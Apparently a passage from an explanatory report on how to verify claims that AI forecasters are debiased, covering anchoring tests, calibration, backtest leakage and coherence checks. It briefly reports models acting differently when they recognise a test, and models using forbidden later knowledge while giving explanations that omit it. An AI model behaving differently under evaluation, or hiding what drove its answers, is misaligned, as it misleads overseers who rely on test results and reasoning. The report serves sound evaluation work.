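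On a medical task with several acceptable diagnoses per patient, a model trained to consider alternatives listed an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 across three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis on its list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the RLCR model.

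## How could a claim of debiasing be verified?

The best way to verify a claim of debiasing is to ask a model the same question twice, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as a random number or the wording, and compare the answers. A good calibration record isn't enough, because a forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated and still strongly anchored.

### Calibrated but anchored

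Suppose a forecaster gives the right probability for every event when it sees no anchor. A random high anchor adds 10 points to its forecast, and a random low anchor subtracts 10:

| True probability | Forecast after low anchor | Forecast after high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |

Forecasts of 60% are given to events with a true probability of 50% after a high anchor and to events with a true probability of 70% after a low one. If the two kinds of event are equally common, 60% of them happen, and the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. If all five kinds of event in the table are equally common, forecasts of 20%, 40% and 80% also look perfectly calibrated. Only the forecasts of 0% and 100%, a fifth of the total, are wrong on average, by 10 points. The expected calibration error is 0.02, which would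 be an excellent result.

Yet an irrelevant number moved every forecast by 10 points. The forecaster's record doesn't show this if each question was asked with only one anchor. Asking every question with both the high and the low anchor would reveal a gap of 20 points each time. Recalibration couldn't fix the forecasts, because half of those at 60% are 10 points too high and half are 10 points too low.

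A less calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a better calibrated one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second is less well calibrated, because one of the five favourites won, which is 20% rather than 10%, but it has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

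### A test protocol

A convincing test has several parts, and each prevents a different false conclusion:

| Part of the test | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Assign anchors and wordings at random | A difference between questions is an effect of the anchor |
| Use questions the model can't answer from memory | Knowing the answer is the same as resisting the anchor |
| Include informative anchors | A model that ignores all evidence is unbiased |
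| Write new items instead of using famous ones | A memorised answer to a textbook problem is good judgment |
| Keep some biases and formats out of development | A fix for one kind of prompt is a general cure |
| Measure accuracy as well as bias | A consistent model must be a good one |
| Register the smallest effect that matters in advance | A lucky or trivial improvement is a success |
| Run an equivalence test | Failing to find a bias proves that there is none |

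Testers need to run each version of a question several times, in its own conversation, to distinguish the anchor's effect from ordinary variation. They also need to run the same prompts without the remedy. If the remedy uses extra computing, it should be compared with a simple method that uses a similar amount. Yuan and colleagues, whose consistency method needs forecasts for several related questions, compared it with an average of ten forecasts of the original question. If another model grades the answers, it shouldn't see any earlier scores, since these can influence its grades.

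Jhang's anchoring experiment shows how to include informative anchors. It presented the same numbers twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as coming from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the anchoring index for the "random" numbers from the index for the "reliable" ones measures how well a model distinguishes the two sources. A model that ignores every number scores zero, and so does one that copies every number. The difference doesn't measure accuracy, because the "reliable" numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5, and a model that knows the answer has good reason to ignore both. In a test with real forecasts, the informative anchor could be a market price, and the model should do at least as well as a forecaster that copies that price.

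Registering the plan in advance guards against mistaking luck for a real effect. If a company tries 20 useless remedies and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one remedy seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Stating the smallest important effect, as Jhang did, guards against treating a trivial improvement as important because a very large test made it statistically significant.

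An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose the smallest anchoring index that matters is 0.10, and a test finds an index of 0.04 with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The effect isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out an index above 0.10. A company can claim that anchoring is negligible only if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. If the true index is zero and the index varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, a test needs about 77 questions to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

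No published study seems to combine all eight parts. Jhang's comes close for anchoring, but it used factual questions instead of forecasts.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Testing calibration takes more questions than testing anchoring. Suppose a forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, and we want to detect an error of 5 points. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the error, the number of forecasts needed is

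n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 500.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. All 500 forecasts must be near 80%. Checking ten levels between 5% and 95% with the same precision would take about 5,000 forecasts. Detecting an error of 2 points at 80% would take about 3,100.

The formula also assumes that the events are independent. If they come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many forecasts. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so the test needs about 1,400 forecasts instead of 500. If a researcher asks about the same event on five dates, the five forecasts share one outcome and count as little more than one for this purpose.

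A single event can also affect hundreds of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that, in September 2024, treats one result of the US presidential election as certain and bases all its forecasts for 2025 on it. If the guess is right, this forecaster could beat an honest one on most political questions. A developer who tests many models and keeps the best may therefore select an overconfident one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that no single event decides the result.

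A paired test of anchoring requires no outcomes and far fewer questions. If the gap between a model's forecasts after high and low anchors has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, about 70 questions are enough to detect an average gap of 5 points with the same power (2.8² × 15² / 5² ≈ 71).

### Backtests and later knowledge

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often run backtests. They ask a model to forecast from a past date, using only what people knew then, and score it on events that have already happened. But the model may have read about those events in training.

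In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested whether models can ignore such knowledge. Their method resembles a paired test of anchoring. In one prompt, they set the date as 15 May 2005, give the current US interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They tell the model not to use any knowledge about the world after 15 May 2002 except these figures. In the other prompt, they keep the same figures but change the date to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have the same information both times, so its forecasts should be about the same.

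The test covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and drew 100 forecasts per prompt from each of three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed on interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a correction for multiple tests. Forecasts under the real and fake dates differed especially around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the fake one, mainly because under the real date they treated the figures as the start of a recession.

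The models' explanations often showed no sign of knowledge they were not supposed to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave sensible reasons for its pessimistic forecasts from November 2008, such as the very low interest rate. But when it saw the same figures with the fake date, it gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

A failure on this test doesn't prove that a model knew the outcome, because the forbidden period includes the three years before the forecast date, which a real forecaster would have known about. Models might also react to the date for some other reason, though in most cases Eliseev and Seleznev found much smaller differences between one future date and another. In a second test, they let the models use everything up to the forecast date. The models failed again, partly because they knew the background to the real figures. But in one forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 mentioned the sharp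 fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which it could only have learned from later texts. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a backtest was free of leaked knowledge either, because that knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

A more common check compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that this check can falsely indicate leakage. The study scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved only after their training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, where their advantage over the human crowd was up to 0.061 larger in Brier score. Models have more information about the period around the end of their training data, and the effect of this legitimate information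 on their scores looks like leakage.

Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happens, so the squared error is 0.36. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. When Zhang and Stadie planted documents about the outcomes in a model's training data, one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The larger improvement is about four times the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket on the Senate races.

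Leakage can also make a forecaster look too cautious. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and leakage moves each forecast a fifth of the way to the outcome. The forecasts become 76% for the 70 events that happen and 56% for the 30 that don't. The calibration curve becomes much too steep, which is the usual sign of hedging. Leakage could therefore hide overconfidence in a backtest, or lead a developer to extremize forecasts that were already extreme enough.

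A model that searches the web can also find information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only in 2021. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information despite the date limits, so they also tested their system on prediction markets that were still open.

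Zhang and Stadie think backtests can still be useful if researchers have a baseline free of leakage to compare them with. They compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with forecasts that related models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped abruptly by 0.078 for events after its training data ended in December 2025, which suggests that outcomes had leaked into its forecasts of earlier events. They found no significant leakage in several other models, but their tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or even larger. A claim that a remedy improves calibration therefore needs forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes, and backtests can serve only as supporting evidence at most.

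### Checks that need no outcomes

Some errors can be detected before any event resolves, because the probabilities of related events must be consistent. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of passing a tax law if it wins, the chance that it does both must be 20%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten rules of this kind and measured each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

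The simplest check is whether the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 58% of questions from forecasting sites, where failing meant an error at least as bad as giving the two outcomes 50% and 60%. Across different models and prompts, violations of the rule in the election example had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the same questions, so more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, so this check is a poor guide to accuracy.

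*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models on a more complete set of related events. It divided a share's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of all 14 combinations of ranges. In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, when it should have given their sum, 78.33%. Someone who bought bets on the two separate ranges at these odds and sold a bet on the combined range would profit whatever happened.

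The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for gpt-oss-120b to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate. When gpt-oss-120b answered all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Testers therefore have to ask related questions in separate conversations, as different users would.

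Coherence checks can sometimes detect an anchor. Suppose a model would give an event 40% and its opposite 60%, but a stray "70%" in each prompt pulls both forecasts a tenth of the way toward it. The forecasts become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. Andrews and Sarkar found that the sentence "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made gpt-oss-120b's forecasts significantly less coherent. But so did a remark about having had coffee, so the number may not have been the cause. This check would also miss an anchor of 50%, which would make the forecasts 41% and 59%, still totaling 100%.

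A forecaster can be coherent but inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model that always answers 50% passes several of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, including the one that tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to satisfy particular checks. This made it more consistent on those checks, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. One method that Yuan and colleagues tried removed all the inconsistency they measured but made the forecasts less accurate.

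Training can improve coherence too. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. This is encouraging because the training rewarded accuracy, not coherence. If a developer trains a model directly on a set of checks, its score on them is no longer good evidence of anything beyond its performance on those checks.

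### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from one that is helping a real user. In a backtest, recognising the test can be enough to reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues' paper on pitfalls gives the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a reasonable question in 2021. A model that realises in 2025 that the question has already resolved can work out that the answer is "no", because the Queen would have turned 100 only in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in an earlier backtest by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, so answering them required no forecasting.

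Anchoring tests can also contain clues that they are tests, because telling a model that a number is random makes the prompt look like a psychology experiment. None of the anchoring experiments described earlier seems to have measured whether models noticed this. A model could pass such a test and still anchor on last year's figure when someone leaves it in a spreadsheet by mistake.

One solution is to use ordinary documents containing numbers that are obviously irrelevant without a label, such as a phone's battery level or an invoice number. Testers could then compare the effect of these numbers with the effect of numbers labelled as random. If the unlabelled numbers have a much larger effect, the labelled test has understated the problem. A model's written reasoning can help testers notice when the model recognises a test, but the fake-date results suggest that reasoning can leave out what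 influenced an answer.

### Models that change after a test

A test result applies only to the system tested. For several of the models in his study, Jhang could record which model he had requested, but he couldn't fully see the company's hidden instructions or settings, or verify that the service stayed the same. According to Paleka and colleagues, most companies keep a model's internal parameters fixed after release but can change the hidden instructions that come with it. Anyone can keep an exact copy of an open model, which makes its results easier to reproduce.

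New search tools, a different prompt or further training could bring a bias back, as further training did to some extent in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. A company should repeat its paired tests whenever it changes the system. The tests for anchoring and framing are easy to repeat because they need only dozens of questions and don't require known outcomes. Calibration takes longer to recheck, so a new version may be in use for months before enough forecasts have resolved to judge its calibration.

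### What a buyer or regulator could ask for

Suppose a company sells a forecasting system as "debiased". A leaderboard position or a single calibration score wouldn't support the claim. A buyer could ask for:

- a dated record of every forecast the system made before the outcomes were known, including forecasts from versions the company later dropped, with results for different kinds of question and a comparison with copying the market price
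- paired tests with random and informative anchors, along with the plan the company registered beforehand and the intervals around the results
- the exact model version, prompts, search tools and number of runs, and a promise to repeat the tests after any change

The last item matters because even researchers often leave out such details. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 papers that introduced benchmarks. Some did not describe the software around the model, and none of the eight papers about agents reported the cost of running the agents.

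For a system that gives advice, there may be no outcomes to record. The buyer could instead ask how often its recommendations change when a prompt is reworded without changing the meaning, and how often they change when the same prompt is repeated. The company should also show that the advice still changes when the facts do, since a system that always recommends caution would pass the rewording test.

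A buyer's own test would be more convincing than any evidence the company supplies. A bank or hospital could take about 70 old cases that have never been public, insert a high irrelevant number in one copy of each and a low one in another, and compare the AI's answers. A regulator could do the same on a larger scale, keeping its questions secret and replacing them after each use. It could test the version that customers receive, without telling the company when.
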